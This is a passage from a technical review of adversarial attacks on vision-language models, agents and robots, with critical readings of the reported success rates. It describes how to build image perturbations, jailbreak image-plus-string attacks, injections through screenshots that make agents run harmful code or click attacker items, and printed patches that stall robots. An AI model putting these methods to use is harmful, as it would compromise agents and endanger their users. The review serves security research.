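averaged over the layers of the language model. Lowering this loss makes the tokens of the question and of the untouched images draw more heavily on the perturbed images, so the damage spreads to pictures the attacker never altered. A further term weakens the link between each image and its label in the prompt, such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on where the altered images appear.

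Across the seven models and five sets of questions about several images, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier attacks. Using two perturbations instead of one helped considerably, but using more than two made little difference.

The contribution of the new terms is less certain. On one question set, Ishmam and colleagues report a success rate of 73.4% for the full method and 68.7% with both the contagious and position terms removed. An appendix to *LAMP* reports a rate of 61.1% with just the contagious term removed, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller loss from removing both.

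Any wrong answer counted as a success, and Ishmam and colleagues don't report how often the same models were wrong on unaltered images. A model that guesses will often be wrong on multiple-choice questions. On NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true, LAMP succeeded against Mantis-CLIP 52.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier attacks succeeded 19% to 31% of the time on the same test, so LAMP did more damage, but it seems to have made the model guess rather than steered it towards a particular answer.

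The lack of a baseline may also explain why the perturbations succeeded at least as often on each of the six other models as on Mantis-CLIP, even though perturbations usually work less well on models other than the one they were made for. Some of the six may have made more mistakes than Mantis-CLIP even without the perturbations.

### One perturbation with several chosen outputs

In *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single perturbation produces different outputs for different kinds of image. The attacker sorts images into categories, assigns each category c its own target text t_c, and looks for one δ such that

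model(x + δ) = t_c for every image x in category c.

In one example, the same perturbation made a model produce a sentence about crayfish for pictures of mountains and an unrelated poetic sentence for pictures of trucks.

Li and colleagues placed this clearly visible perturbation either in a frame six pixels wide around the picture or in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels in each corner, and let those pixels take any value. They had full access to the three models they attacked, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

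They explain the effect with a linear approximation of the vision encoder φ around the perturbation:

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(δ) + J·x,

where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at δ. The term φ(δ) is the same for every picture and moves them all into an unusual region of the encoder's output. The term J·x depends on the picture and separates the categories within that region. Experiments on LLaVA fit this description. When Li and colleagues put the perturbation on a black image, the resulting vector lay in the middle of those from the attacked photographs, which formed a separate group for each category.

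The formula is only a rough approximation. Its error grew with the size of the input, and on LLaVA it reached 91% of the length of the true vector. Li and colleagues also derive a limit that doesn't depend on it. If two images are a distance of 2 apart and their vectors must be 10 apart to trigger different targets, an encoder that stretches distances by at most a factor of 4 can't separate them enough, whatever the perturbation. Very similar images are therefore the hardest to send to different targets.

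The attack adds a margin loss to the usual log-probability to keep the categories apart. This loss penalizes the perturbation when an image's own target isn't clearly more probable than the targets of the other categories. It raised success by six percentage points on average. Optimizing in the rescaled pixel values that the encoder receives mattered much more. Without it, success on Qwen2.5-VL with five targets fell from 66% to zero.

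When the frame encoded two targets, Qwen2.5-VL produced the exact target for 93% of new images. The rate was 77% with three targets, 61% with four, 66% with five and 31% with nine. The test sets were small, which may be why five targets did better than four. Li and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the limited number of pixels available to encode the targets. In support of this, widening the frame from four to eight pixels raised the rate on LLaVA with eight targets from 22% to 56%.

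They also tested frames from driving videos. They sorted each video's frames into five situations and gave each situation a dangerous target instruction, such as "accelerate". The average success rate on new frames was 62%. InternVL3 produced the right target for every training frame but only 61% of the new ones, so the perturbation had partly overfit to its training images.

Most of these tests used the single prompt "Describe this image". When Li and colleagues optimized over 50 prompts and tested ten others, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 but only 14% on LLaVA. The difficulty with new prompts that Luo and colleagues found therefore remains for at least some models.

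### Changing the answer and inserting content

Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that the success rates of 60% to 80% reported for universal attacks often conflate changing the model's answer with inserting the attacker's intended content into it. An attacker who wants a model to recommend a fraudulent website gains little if the model only describes the picture badly.

They measured the two outcomes separately. For disruption, a text-matching program compared the answers to the clean and altered images and counted them as different if their similarity was below 0.85. A language model also judged how far the meaning had changed. For injection, the same model checked for the attacker's content and distinguished between the exact phrase, closely related content ("account number" for "card number") and content only loosely related in theme.

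Liu and Lao used seven pictures, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and seven target phrases, such as "visit www.example.com". They asked 15 harmless questions about each altered picture and collected 6,615 pairs of answers from four small open models. A third of the pairs came from BLIP-2, whose answers never differed within a pair, so the table also shows the rates without it, calculated from their figures.

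| Outcome | All four models | Without BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changed | 66.4% | 99.5% |
| Meaning changed substantially or completely | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Any trace of the attacker's content | 0.756% | 1.13% |
| Closely related content or the exact phrase | 0.287% | 0.43% |
| Exact phrase | 0.030% | 0.045% |

Only two of 6,615 answers contained the exact phrase. Both came from Qwen2.5-VL, which reproduced the web address when asked about a screenshot of code.

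The judge probably missed some cases of injection. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled a sample of the same answers and marked three as closely related content, two of which the judge had missed. Even if the true injection rate were three times the measured rate, it would still be far below the disruption rate.

The disruption figures are less informative than they look because any change of wording counts as disruption. For Qwen2-VL, the program counted every answer as changed, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%. Liu and Lao also don't report a comparison with random noise of the same size, which might change the wording of many answers too.

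Liu and Lao treat BLIP-2's unchanged answers as a sign of robustness and suggest that its narrow connector, which passes only 32 vectors to the language model, filters out the perturbation. But they note in their appendix that BLIP-2 repeated the question for both clean and altered images. Luo and colleagues had also made BLIP-2 answer "unknown" to 92% of prompts at the same budget, so its connector doesn't block attacks in general.

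They also suggest that injections cluster on documents and screenshots, where a web address or account number would fit naturally. This seems true of the clearer cases, but if loose traces also count, the four documents and screenshots average 7.25 injections each, compared with 7 for the three photographs.

The low injection rate applies to one combination of methods. Liu and Lao started with Rahmatullaev and colleagues' universal image, which carries the target phrase but doesn't look like a photograph, and used AnyAttack's network to convert it into faint noise for ordinary pictures. That network was never trained to preserve exact words, and Liu and Lao think the conversion erased much of the phrase. They didn't measure how often the original image inserts its target phrase, so their result can't show that universal attacks in general fail to insert theirs.

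Their criticism also applies more directly to LAMP than to the several high success rates that come from jailbreaks, which don't require the model to repeat a chosen phrase. LAMP's 75.8% is close to CroPA's 74% on OpenFlamingo with ten prompts, but LAMP's figure counts any wrong answer on many images and models, while CroPA's counts only the exact target on one image and one model.

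## Changing the image and the text together

CroPA shifts a prompt's embeddings while it computes the adversarial image, then discards the shifts. An attacker who can also submit the text can keep both changes. This should help, because changing either input can mislead a model that relates images to text. But the two changes may partly cancel out if the attacker computes them separately.

### When two changes cancel

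In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) studied this problem on CLIP, ALBEF and TCL, which are all trained on images and captions. All three have an image encoder and a text encoder, and ALBEF and TCL also have a network that merges the two outputs into a joint embedding. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and replace one word or piece of a word.

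Suppose the joint embedding of a photograph and its caption is a point in a plane, at (0, 0). Replacing a word moves the point by (3, 0), a distance of 3, and perturbing the image moves it by (−3, 4), a distance of 5. If the two shifts add, making both changes moves the point to (0, 4), only 4 from the start, so the attacker would have done better to change only the image. An image shift of (3, 4) also has length 5, but together with the word change it moves the point to (6, 4), about 7.2 from the start. The results differ because the angle between the two shifts is about 127° in the first case and 53° in the second.

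Zhang and colleagues' method, Co-Attack, changes the text first, because words are harder to optimize. It then runs PGD on the image with the altered text t′ in place:

maximize D( m(x + δ, t′), m(x, t′) ) + α · D( m(x + δ, t′), m(x, t) ),

where m is the joint embedding, D measures how far apart two embeddings are, and α is 3. The second term rewards distance from the original pair, so the image change has to add to what the word has already done. When Zhang and colleagues measured the angles, separately computed changes met at anything from 0° to 180°, while Co-Attack's were mostly below 90°.

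For CLIP the geometry is reversed, because it has no joint embedding and compares the image's point with the caption's. If the image and caption both start near (0, 0) and move to (3, 1) and (3, 0), both have moved far, but they are only 1 apart and still match. Co-Attack therefore also pushes the image away from the altered caption. An image at (−3, 1) would be 6.1 from that caption.

Cancelling did occur in one test, where the model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture. On ALBEF, changing only the image succeeded 77.3% of the time. Changing the text separately as well lowered this to 70.6%, while coordinating the two changes with Co-Attack raised it to 79.3%. But when the attacks targeted ALBEF's joint embedding instead of its final prediction, changing both separately worked better than changing only the image (52.7% against 42.3%).

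Zhang and colleagues also tested retrieval, where the model must find the right caption for a photograph. The table gives success rates on 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K, which has five captions per photograph. The CLIP model here uses a transformer as its image encoder.

| Victim | Text only | Image only | Both, separately | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 7.7 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 70.6 |
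| CLIP | 19.6 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |

The gain from changing the text as well as the image is large for CLIP but less certain for ALBEF, because Zhang and colleagues elsewhere report 66.1% for an image-only attack on ALBEF. On COCO photographs, Co-Attack did slightly worse against ALBEF than changing the image and text separately (58.8% versus 60.5%).

### Several captions and several image sizes

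All these results are white-box. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Set-level Guidance Attack* that Co-Attack's success rate fell from 77.2% on ALBEF to 15.2% when they moved the same examples to TCL, which has the same architecture but different training. Around half of the failures occurred because Co-Attack pushes the image away from only one caption. A photograph has many correct captions, and on TCL the altered image often matched another of them.

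The Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) uses about five captions for each image. It first alters one word in each caption to move the caption away from the image. It then looks for an image that is far from all the altered captions at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original:

minimize Σᵢ Σₛ cos( f(resize(x + δ, s)), g(tᵢ′) ),

where f and g are the image and text encoders, i runs over the captions and s over the sizes. Finally, it alters the caption again, this time to move it away from the finished image. The budgets are the same as Co-Attack's.

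The next table gives attack success rates on the task of finding the caption of a Flickr30K photograph. For Co-Attack on CLIP, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 73.8% and Lu and colleagues report 93.3%. They seem to count successes differently, so only figures within one table are comparable.

| Computed on → tested on | Image only | Text only | Both, separately | Co-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
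| ALBEF → ALBEF | 52.5 | 11.6 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 97.2 |
| ALBEF → TCL | 3.1 | 12.6 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 45.4 |
| ALBEF → CLIP | 9.0 | 29.3 | 31.2 | 23.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP → CLIP | 70.9 | 28.3 | 79.8 | 93.3 | 99.1 |
| CLIP → ALBEF | 2.5 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 13.4 |

SGA clearly improves on Co-Attack between ALBEF and TCL, where it tripled the success rate, but it adds much less between dissimilar models. Changing one word alone transferred from ALBEF to CLIP almost as well as SGA and better than Co-Attack. When the task was to find the photograph for a caption, changing the image and text separately beat SGA on that pair of models, 45.2% to 44.2%, and changing only the word reached 43.2%. Lu and colleagues conclude that changing both inputs consistently transfers better than changing one. The table mostly supports this, but much of the transfer to CLIP seems to come from the changed word.

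There are two likely reasons for this. The image budget of 2/255 is very small for a transfer attack, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed 16/255 when they compared such attacks on classifiers. A new word may also change the caption's meaning, in which case any competent model should return a different picture.

Captioning tests the images alone, because it doesn't use the attacker's text. Lu and colleagues computed adversarial images on ALBEF and gave them to BLIP, a model that writes captions. BLIP's caption score fell from 133.3 to 125.5 with Co-Attack's images and to 116.0 with SGA's, so the captions remained largely correct.

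### Joint attacks on models that write answers

In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined a jailbreak image with a computed string of text added to the request. Their method alternates between improving the image by PGD with the string fixed and improving the string by a version of GCG with the image fixed. The string had 10 tokens, and there was no limit on how much the image could be changed. They optimized both on 25 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer did what the request asked.

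| Computed on → tested on | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B → LLaVA-7B | 75 | 46 | 80 |
| MiniGPT-v2 → MiniGPT-v2 | 77 | 66 | 85 |
| LLaVA-7B → LLaVA-13B | 10 | 24 | 46 |
| MiniGPT-v2 → LLaVA-7B | 23 | 41 | 50 |
| LLaVA-7B → CogVLM-17B | 38 | 34 | 40 |

On the models used to optimize the attacks, the joint attack gained 34 and 19 points over the image-only attack but only 5 and 8 over the text-only attack, which used a string twice as long. Transfer to the larger LLaVA improved most. Some of that improvement may come from variance tuning, which the joint attack applied to both the image and the string but the other two attacks did not use. The comparison also omits how often the models complied without an attack. InstructBLIP, another target model, gave a stock refusal at most 1% of the time under every attack, so it may rarely have refused even without one.

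In *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker wants a wrong answer to a question about a picture. The surrogate turns an image and a question into one embedding, and training has brought this close to the embedding of the correct answer a. The attack then pushes the two apart:

minimize cos( e(x + δ, q′), g(a) ) + λ₁ · (how unlikely the wording of q′ is) + λ₂ · (how far q′ departs from q in meaning),

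where e is the surrogate and g encodes the answer. The image budget is 8/255. Instead of swapping words one at a time, the attack learns a probability for every possible token at each position in the question, which makes gradients usable, and then samples a question from those probabilities.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues tested their joint attack on 1,000 questions that the target models had answered correctly. It succeeded 94.3% of the time on ViLT, a small model that picks its answer from a list, and 91.0% on BLIP and 80.4% on GIT, which both generate their answers. The best image-only attack reached 65.2% on ViLT and 25.0% on BLIP. But the image-only attacks were other researchers' methods, and an earlier joint attack reached only 48.8% on BLIP, so the choice of method matters a great deal. Without an image-only version of the new attack, nobody can tell how much changing the question contributed.

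*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) compares changing the image and text together with changing either alone, for an attack meant to produce a chosen answer on any image and prompt. On LLaVA, the similarity between the model's answers and the target was 0.872 with both changes, 0.693 with the image alone and 0.681 with the text alone. These figures deserve little weight. The paper gives the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and image collection tested, its method also beats the stronger rival by exactly 0.050 on all four tasks, which would be a strange coincidence in separate measurements. The text change also doesn't correspond to any words an attacker could type into a commercial model, because it is a shift in the prompt's embeddings.

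### Who writes the prompt

A joint attack is realistic when the attacker controls both the image and the text, as when someone tries to jailbreak a chatbot or a seller uploads a product photograph with its description. But in Schlarmann and Hein's scenario, an honest user asks about a picture found online, so the attacker can't change the question. Ramesh Babu and colleagues' attack wouldn't work as designed there, nor would the text half of SGA when the caption is someone else's search query.

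Other attacks change only the image. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, computed images that cause wrong answers to questions the attacker doesn't know, and report results comparable to attacks on known questions. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) works under the same limit. One of the rival attacks in its tests prints an instruction inside the picture. For that attack, the researchers used a prompt asking the model to describe the picture's "content and text", since the model might otherwise not read the instruction, so even an image-only attack can depend on the prompt. Agents, by contrast, may read pictures and text from several outside sources, and *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) proposes attacking several of these at once.

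Text can also help an attacker who changes only pixels. In *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker combines AttackVLM's two surrogate objectives, with one gradient towards the target text and another towards a generated picture of it. The two gradients often conflict, because the picture contains details that aren't in the text. They conflicted for 15.5% of images at the first step and 83.5% near the end.

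Huang and colleagues' remedy uses the same geometry as Co-Attack. If the text gradient points along (1, 0) and the image gradient is (−3, 4), the method removes the −3, which points against the text gradient, and adds the text gradient to the remaining (0, 4). They report a 96% success rate on GPT-4o and gains of up to 14% over earlier methods.

### Why limits on words are harder to set

Anyone can check a pixel budget by subtracting the original image from the altered one. Co-Attack and SGA limit changes to the text by counting replaced words or tokens, and *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) still does the same. This count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "a dog on a beach" to "a cat on a beach" replaces one word, and a model that then returns a photograph of a cat is correct. One word is also a large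 share of a short text. Fang and colleagues note that questions in VQA v2 average 6.21 words, so replacing one word changes about a sixth of a typical question, whereas a pixel change of 2/255 is less than 1% of the pixel's range.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) distinguishes four things that an attacker might have to preserve: the meaning, the grammar, most of the original characters or words, and an unsuspicious appearance. These can conflict, and human judges are needed to assess meaning and appearance. Judges may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even if the meanings are different, so the study recommends asking them directly whether the meaning is the same.

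Co-Attack and SGA can change a caption's meaning because both choose replacement words with BERT-Attack. It uses a language model to propose words that fit the context, and "happy" and "sad" fit many of the same contexts. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), human raters generally disagreed that the words chosen by several such attacks preserved the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also found that the changes altered what people understood. Neither study tested image captions, but in some of the text-only attacks counted as successes in the retrieval tables, the model probably responded correctly to a caption that now describes something else.

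Stricter limits would remove such cases but might also make many automatic attacks fail. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers recruited online changed words one by one while watching a classifier's response, and they often fooled it without changing the meaning. So valid adversarial text exists, at least for a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. The volunteers' examples read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms, but the volunteers needed far fewer attempts.

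A jailbreaker can ignore most of these limits, since the computed string doesn't have to pass for ordinary writing. The main constraint is that a filter may detect improbable text. Wang, Hu and colleagues cite this risk as a reason for moving part of the attack into the image, which let them halve the length of the string.

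## Attacks on computer-use agents and robots

An agent that misreads an altered picture can order the wrong product or post a comment before anyone checks, whereas a chatbot's user sees the wrong answer and may notice the error. But attacks on agents and robots can fail in more ways. The attacker usually controls only a small part of what the screenshot or camera shows, and misreading that part does harm only if the model then selects a harmful action and the surrounding software carries it out. Researchers measure success at different steps, so a high success rate may refer to anything from wrong captions to completed purchases.

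### Surviving a camera or a screenshot

Most of the attacks above assume that the model receives exactly the pixel values the attacker computed. But the values a camera records vary with distance, angle and lighting, and printing also changes the colours. Researchers first dealt with this problem on classifiers, using two techniques that *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces to work from 2017 and 2018.

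One is the adversarial patch, a small visible area whose pixels may take any value. The attacker prints it and puts it in the scene. The other, expectation over transformation, computes the patch over many random views:

minimize (1/K) · Σₖ L( x with Tₖ(p) placed in it, a_target ),

where p is the patch and each Tₖ is a random change of angle, size or brightness. This is the average used for universal perturbations, taken over views instead of images.

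Screenshots avoid the distortions of a camera, but the agent's software often shrinks them to fit the model, which can remove some of the attacker's changes. Each new pixel is roughly an average of several old ones. If four neighbouring values change by +8, −8, +8 and −8, the average change is zero, whereas if all four change by +8, the average change is +8. The attacker therefore includes the resizing in the optimization. Other pictures and captions on the page can also affect the attack because they may contradict the altered image.

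### One image on a web page

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested agents on 200 tasks in a simulated shopping site, classified-ads site and forum. The attacker played an ordinary seller or poster who could change one image by at most 16 brightness levels. That image covered less than 5% of the screenshot. Some attacks aimed to give the agent a false belief, for example about a product's colour or price. Others aimed to make it take an action, such as putting the product in the shopping cart.

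Many of these agents use a small open captioning model to describe each picture for the main model. Wu and colleagues used PGD against the captioner to make it output a sentence of their choice, such as an instruction to the agent. The attack succeeded in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V as the main model and 31% with GPT-4o.

In the GPT-4o test, the captioner repeated the attacker's message in 92% of cases, so the model often received the message without acting on it. Not all of the 31% were harmful actions, because some goals only required the agent to include a false statement in its answer.

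Without an open captioner, the attacker had to rely on CLIP surrogates, and success on GPT-4o fell to 19% when the model wrote its own captions and 10% when it used none. Wu and colleagues investigated the drop by putting four pictures on a blank page and asking the model to find the one that matched the attacker's description. The attack worked 55% of the time when the altered picture was large relative to the page and no text described the original, but only 13% of the time when the picture was small and had a correct description nearby. Computing the perturbation at a resolution of 180 pixels also helped the attack, probably because it reduced overfitting to the surrogates. The size at which the model then saw the picture made little difference.

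Some agents use a second model to check whether the task has been done properly. When the attacker's caption reached only the main model, this check lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25%. When the caption also reached the checker, the rate rose to 36%, because the checker approved more of the actions the attacker wanted and sometimes recommended them.

### Programs hidden in a screenshot

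*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that operate a whole Windows computer. The altered image covers about a seventh of the screen and is either part of the desktop background or a post on a social media site. The agents used Llama 3.2 Vision, and the attacker had the model's weights.

The attack has to make the model output one of two complete programs, 33 or 52 tokens long. One exhausts the computer's memory, and the other opens a pornographic website. Aichberger and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the output matched the program exactly. The agent's software runs the code the model writes, so a matching output leads almost directly to the action.

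Aichberger and colleagues first optimized an image for one request and one screenshot. It worked every time on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. They then optimized images over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took at least 20,000 steps. These images worked every time on new requests and new screenshots when the model always picked its most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled tokens at random. The researchers assumed that no icon covered the image on the desktop and that the altered post came first in the feed.

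Many agents first run a program that finds the buttons and text on the screen and draws numbered boxes around them. When Aichberger and colleagues replaced this program with one they had not used in the optimization, the attack's success rate without random sampling fell to between 40% and 98%. Changing the model reduced success more. An image optimized on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision worked on all three but failed on a fourth, much as jailbreak images fail on models outside the group they were optimized for.

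### Counting the clicks

Even when an attack changes the model's output, the agent may do nothing or take an action the attacker didn't intend. Many web agents label the items on a page and ask the model to choose a label. If the attacker's product is item 3 when the image is optimized but item 5 when the user loads the page, a model that outputs "click 3" buys another seller's product. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item.

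The WebMirage attack alters one product picture or profile photo by at most 16/255. During optimization, it moves the picture around the page, changes its neighbours and updates the target label each time. The agent's software extracts a short command from the model's answer and discards the rest, so the loss covers only the tokens that determine that command. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

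The 91.9% is an average over four agent set-ups and 2,250 tasks, and the attacker had full access to the open models involved. Han and colleagues included only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item before the attack, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the figure much. The strongest earlier attack reached 17.4%, though Han and colleagues had to adapt it to a task it wasn't designed for. The 91.9% was measured on page layouts used to optimize the attack, and on new layouts success fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of site.

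One of the agents clicked the wrong item in 90.0% of runs and went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%, so it rarely changed course after the wrong click. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a perturbation can lead to a completed action and not just a mistaken perception.

WebMirage depends heavily on access to the agent's model or a close relative. Its images transferred 81.2% to 93.5% of the time to close relatives of the model they were computed on, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time to other model families. An attacker who doesn't know which model a shopper's agent uses would therefore usually fail.

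### Two shopping agents

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tested three attacks on two agents sent to buy products such as sweaters and trousers from a small online shop built for the study. The agents used the seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and each attack had a budget of 16/255. Two of the attacks used the gradients of the agent's model. Of these, the basic iterative method, from Kurakin and colleagues, starts at the original image, while PGD starts at a random point within the budget. The third attack changed the image's frequencies instead of individual pixels, to push the image's embedding in four CLIP encoders away from its original value.

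Each percentage comes from 630 trials. The first row shows how often the agents failed to buy the right product without an attack.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| Basic iterative method | 52.6 | 6.5 |
| PGD | 53.8 | 7.7 |
| CLIP-based | 66.9 | 15.5 |

Paredes La Torre defines success as buying the attacker's product, but the reported success rates are 100% minus the share of correct purchases. They include ordinary mistakes and purchases that the attacker had no reason to want. In one example, an agent told to buy trousers chose a golf bag, although the altered picture showed a sweatshirt. Compared with no attack, the three attacks raised LLaVA's failure rate by 43 to 57 percentage points and Qwen's by 5 to 14.

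Paredes La Torre suggests that differences in architecture explain the gap and leaves identifying them to future work. A simpler possible explanation for the CLIP-based attack is that one of its four surrogates is the encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. The attacker therefore had an exact copy of part of LLaVA but not of Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own encoder.

This can't explain the gap in the other two rows, where the attacker had each victim's weights. Full access should be an advantage, but those attacks did worse than the CLIP-based one on both models, so they were probably far from the strongest possible. With the same budget, WebMirage succeeded 92.5% of the time on Qwen2-VL, the previous model in the family. Qwen2.5-VL may be harder to fool than LLaVA-1.5, but its low failure rates here are poor evidence that it is safe.

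All four studies of software agents used simulated systems, staged shops or altered images that only the researchers' browser displayed. They show that such attacks are possible, but not that criminals use them. The doctored phishing pages that NIST describes came from real attackers, but they targeted an image classifier.

### Patches that stop a robot

Most of the models that control robots in these studies are vision-language-action models, which output movements of an arm and gripper instead of text. An attacker can leave a printed patch on the table and doesn't need access to the robot's software once the patch is finished.

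Liu and colleagues computed a patch 25 centimetres square and placed it under an object that the robot had to handle. During optimization, they rotated the patch at random, varied its brightness and contrast, and calculated how it would look from a fixed camera and from one on the robot's wrist, with objects hiding parts of it. The attack pushed the model's internal vectors, just before the step that turns them into movements, as far as possible from their values without the patch. It didn't aim for a particular wrong movement.

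They computed the patch on one model, FastWAM, and used it unchanged on four others. Two of the five, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, are vision-language-action models. The other three also use predictions of how the scene will change. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that each robot completed, with 400 attempts in each condition. The last column gives results for the version of the patch that maximizes the angle between the altered and original vectors.

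| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

The random patch is an important comparison because any large, colourful square may confuse a robot. On FastWAM, it does about half as much damage as the optimized patch, but on LaWAM only about a tenth as much. The effect also depends on where the patch is. When Liu and colleagues put the same optimized patch elsewhere on the table, the robots completed between 50.5% and 91.0% of tasks.

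The attacker can also choose which object the robot fails to handle. In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second object. The robots then completed 2.3% of the tasks, but in 90.4% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly.

How well a patch transfers also depends on the model used to compute it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch computed on OpenVLA cut the success rate of an OpenVLA-derived model in simulation from 98.25% to 5.75%. When Liu and colleagues adapted the attack so that the patch was computed on FastWAM instead, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 66.3% of its tasks.

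In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed a patch to look like an ordinary picture and make the robot perform a chosen movement, such as staying still. They altered a normal image with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, which kept the result looking natural. When the attack used OpenVLA's gradients, the model failed every simulated task. When the attack used only the model's predicted movements, it failed 86.0% of tasks, compared with 23.5% without a patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place. The version without gradients used 204,800 queries per patch, so an attacker would need almost unlimited access to the model.

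These two robot studies also label some simulator results "physical." For those tests, the researchers computed the patch on a model trained with recordings of real robots, then tried it on simulated robots. OpenVLA failed 79.3% of tasks under the gradient-free attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, and the attacked model in *When Robots Obey the Patch* completed 40.25% of tasks.

There is much less evidence from real robots. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a robot arm putting a slice of bread into a basket froze when the printed patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed it, and froze again when they put it back. This is a convincing demonstration for one task, but the main results include no physical success rate. Liu and colleagues also report that their printed patches disrupted a real robot, but they give no rate for this alongside their simulated results. *Partially Observable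 Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports disruption in real environments, using a patch computed from only the first part of a robot's run.

The rates from simulation include every failed task. An arm that stops above the table and an arm that knocks over a glass both count as failures, so the rates don't measure how often the robot moves dangerously.

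### A torch and a paper cut-out

An attacker can also change the lighting without altering the objects. Earlier researchers fooled classifiers with projectors, laser beams, shadows and reflected light, mostly on traffic signs. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) shone a torch through coloured plastic and a paper cut-out to cast a coloured triangle.

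Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles that determine its corners. Zhao and colleagues searched for good values with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It starts with 50 random triangles. In each of up to 200 rounds, it keeps the triangles that most reduce CLIP's confidence in the correct label, then combines and slightly changes them.

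In the digital tests, Zhao and colleagues drew the triangle onto photographs. This reduced the accuracy of four CLIP models from 93–98% to 11–36%. The same images reduced LLaVA-1.5's score on questions about the photographs from 68% to 24%, and its caption score from 78.6% to 56.2%. The triangle is plainly visible and may cover something the question asks about. They compared the attack with other lighting attacks but not with randomly chosen triangles, so it is unclear how much the optimization contributed.

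For the physical tests, they filmed household objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. Under the light, one LVLM described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and another mistook a backpack for a vase. They give examples like these but no overall success rate for LVLMs.

The digital results did not predict the physical ones well. OpenAI's CLIP had the lowest accuracy of the four encoders in the digital test but was among the less affected in the physical test with real light. Zhao and colleagues tested only models that label images, describe them or answer questions about them, so it is still unknown whether a robot would reach for the wrong object under such a light.

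## Hardened vision encoders and other defences

An attack on a vision-language model usually begins by changing the vectors that the vision encoder passes to the language model. If most of the weakness lies in the encoder, a more robust one should protect the whole system, even if the language model stays the same. Researchers have tested this by replacing the encoder of an open model with one that had undergone adversarial training, the best-established defence for image classifiers. Other defences require no retraining. They alter the image or the prompt at run time, or let the model reason for longer before it answers.

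### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers its loss on the worst altered version of each image:

minimize over θ: Σ maxδ L(θ; x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where θ stands for the network's weights and the sum runs over the training images x and their labels y. The inner maximization is an attack. PGD looks for the perturbation that most raises the loss, and the network then learns from the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary one. After each update the old perturbations no longer fit the network, so PGD has to compute new ones. With ten PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

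Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments with small colour photographs, training at 8/255 reduced a large classifier's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the trained classifier still got more than half of the images wrong under attack.

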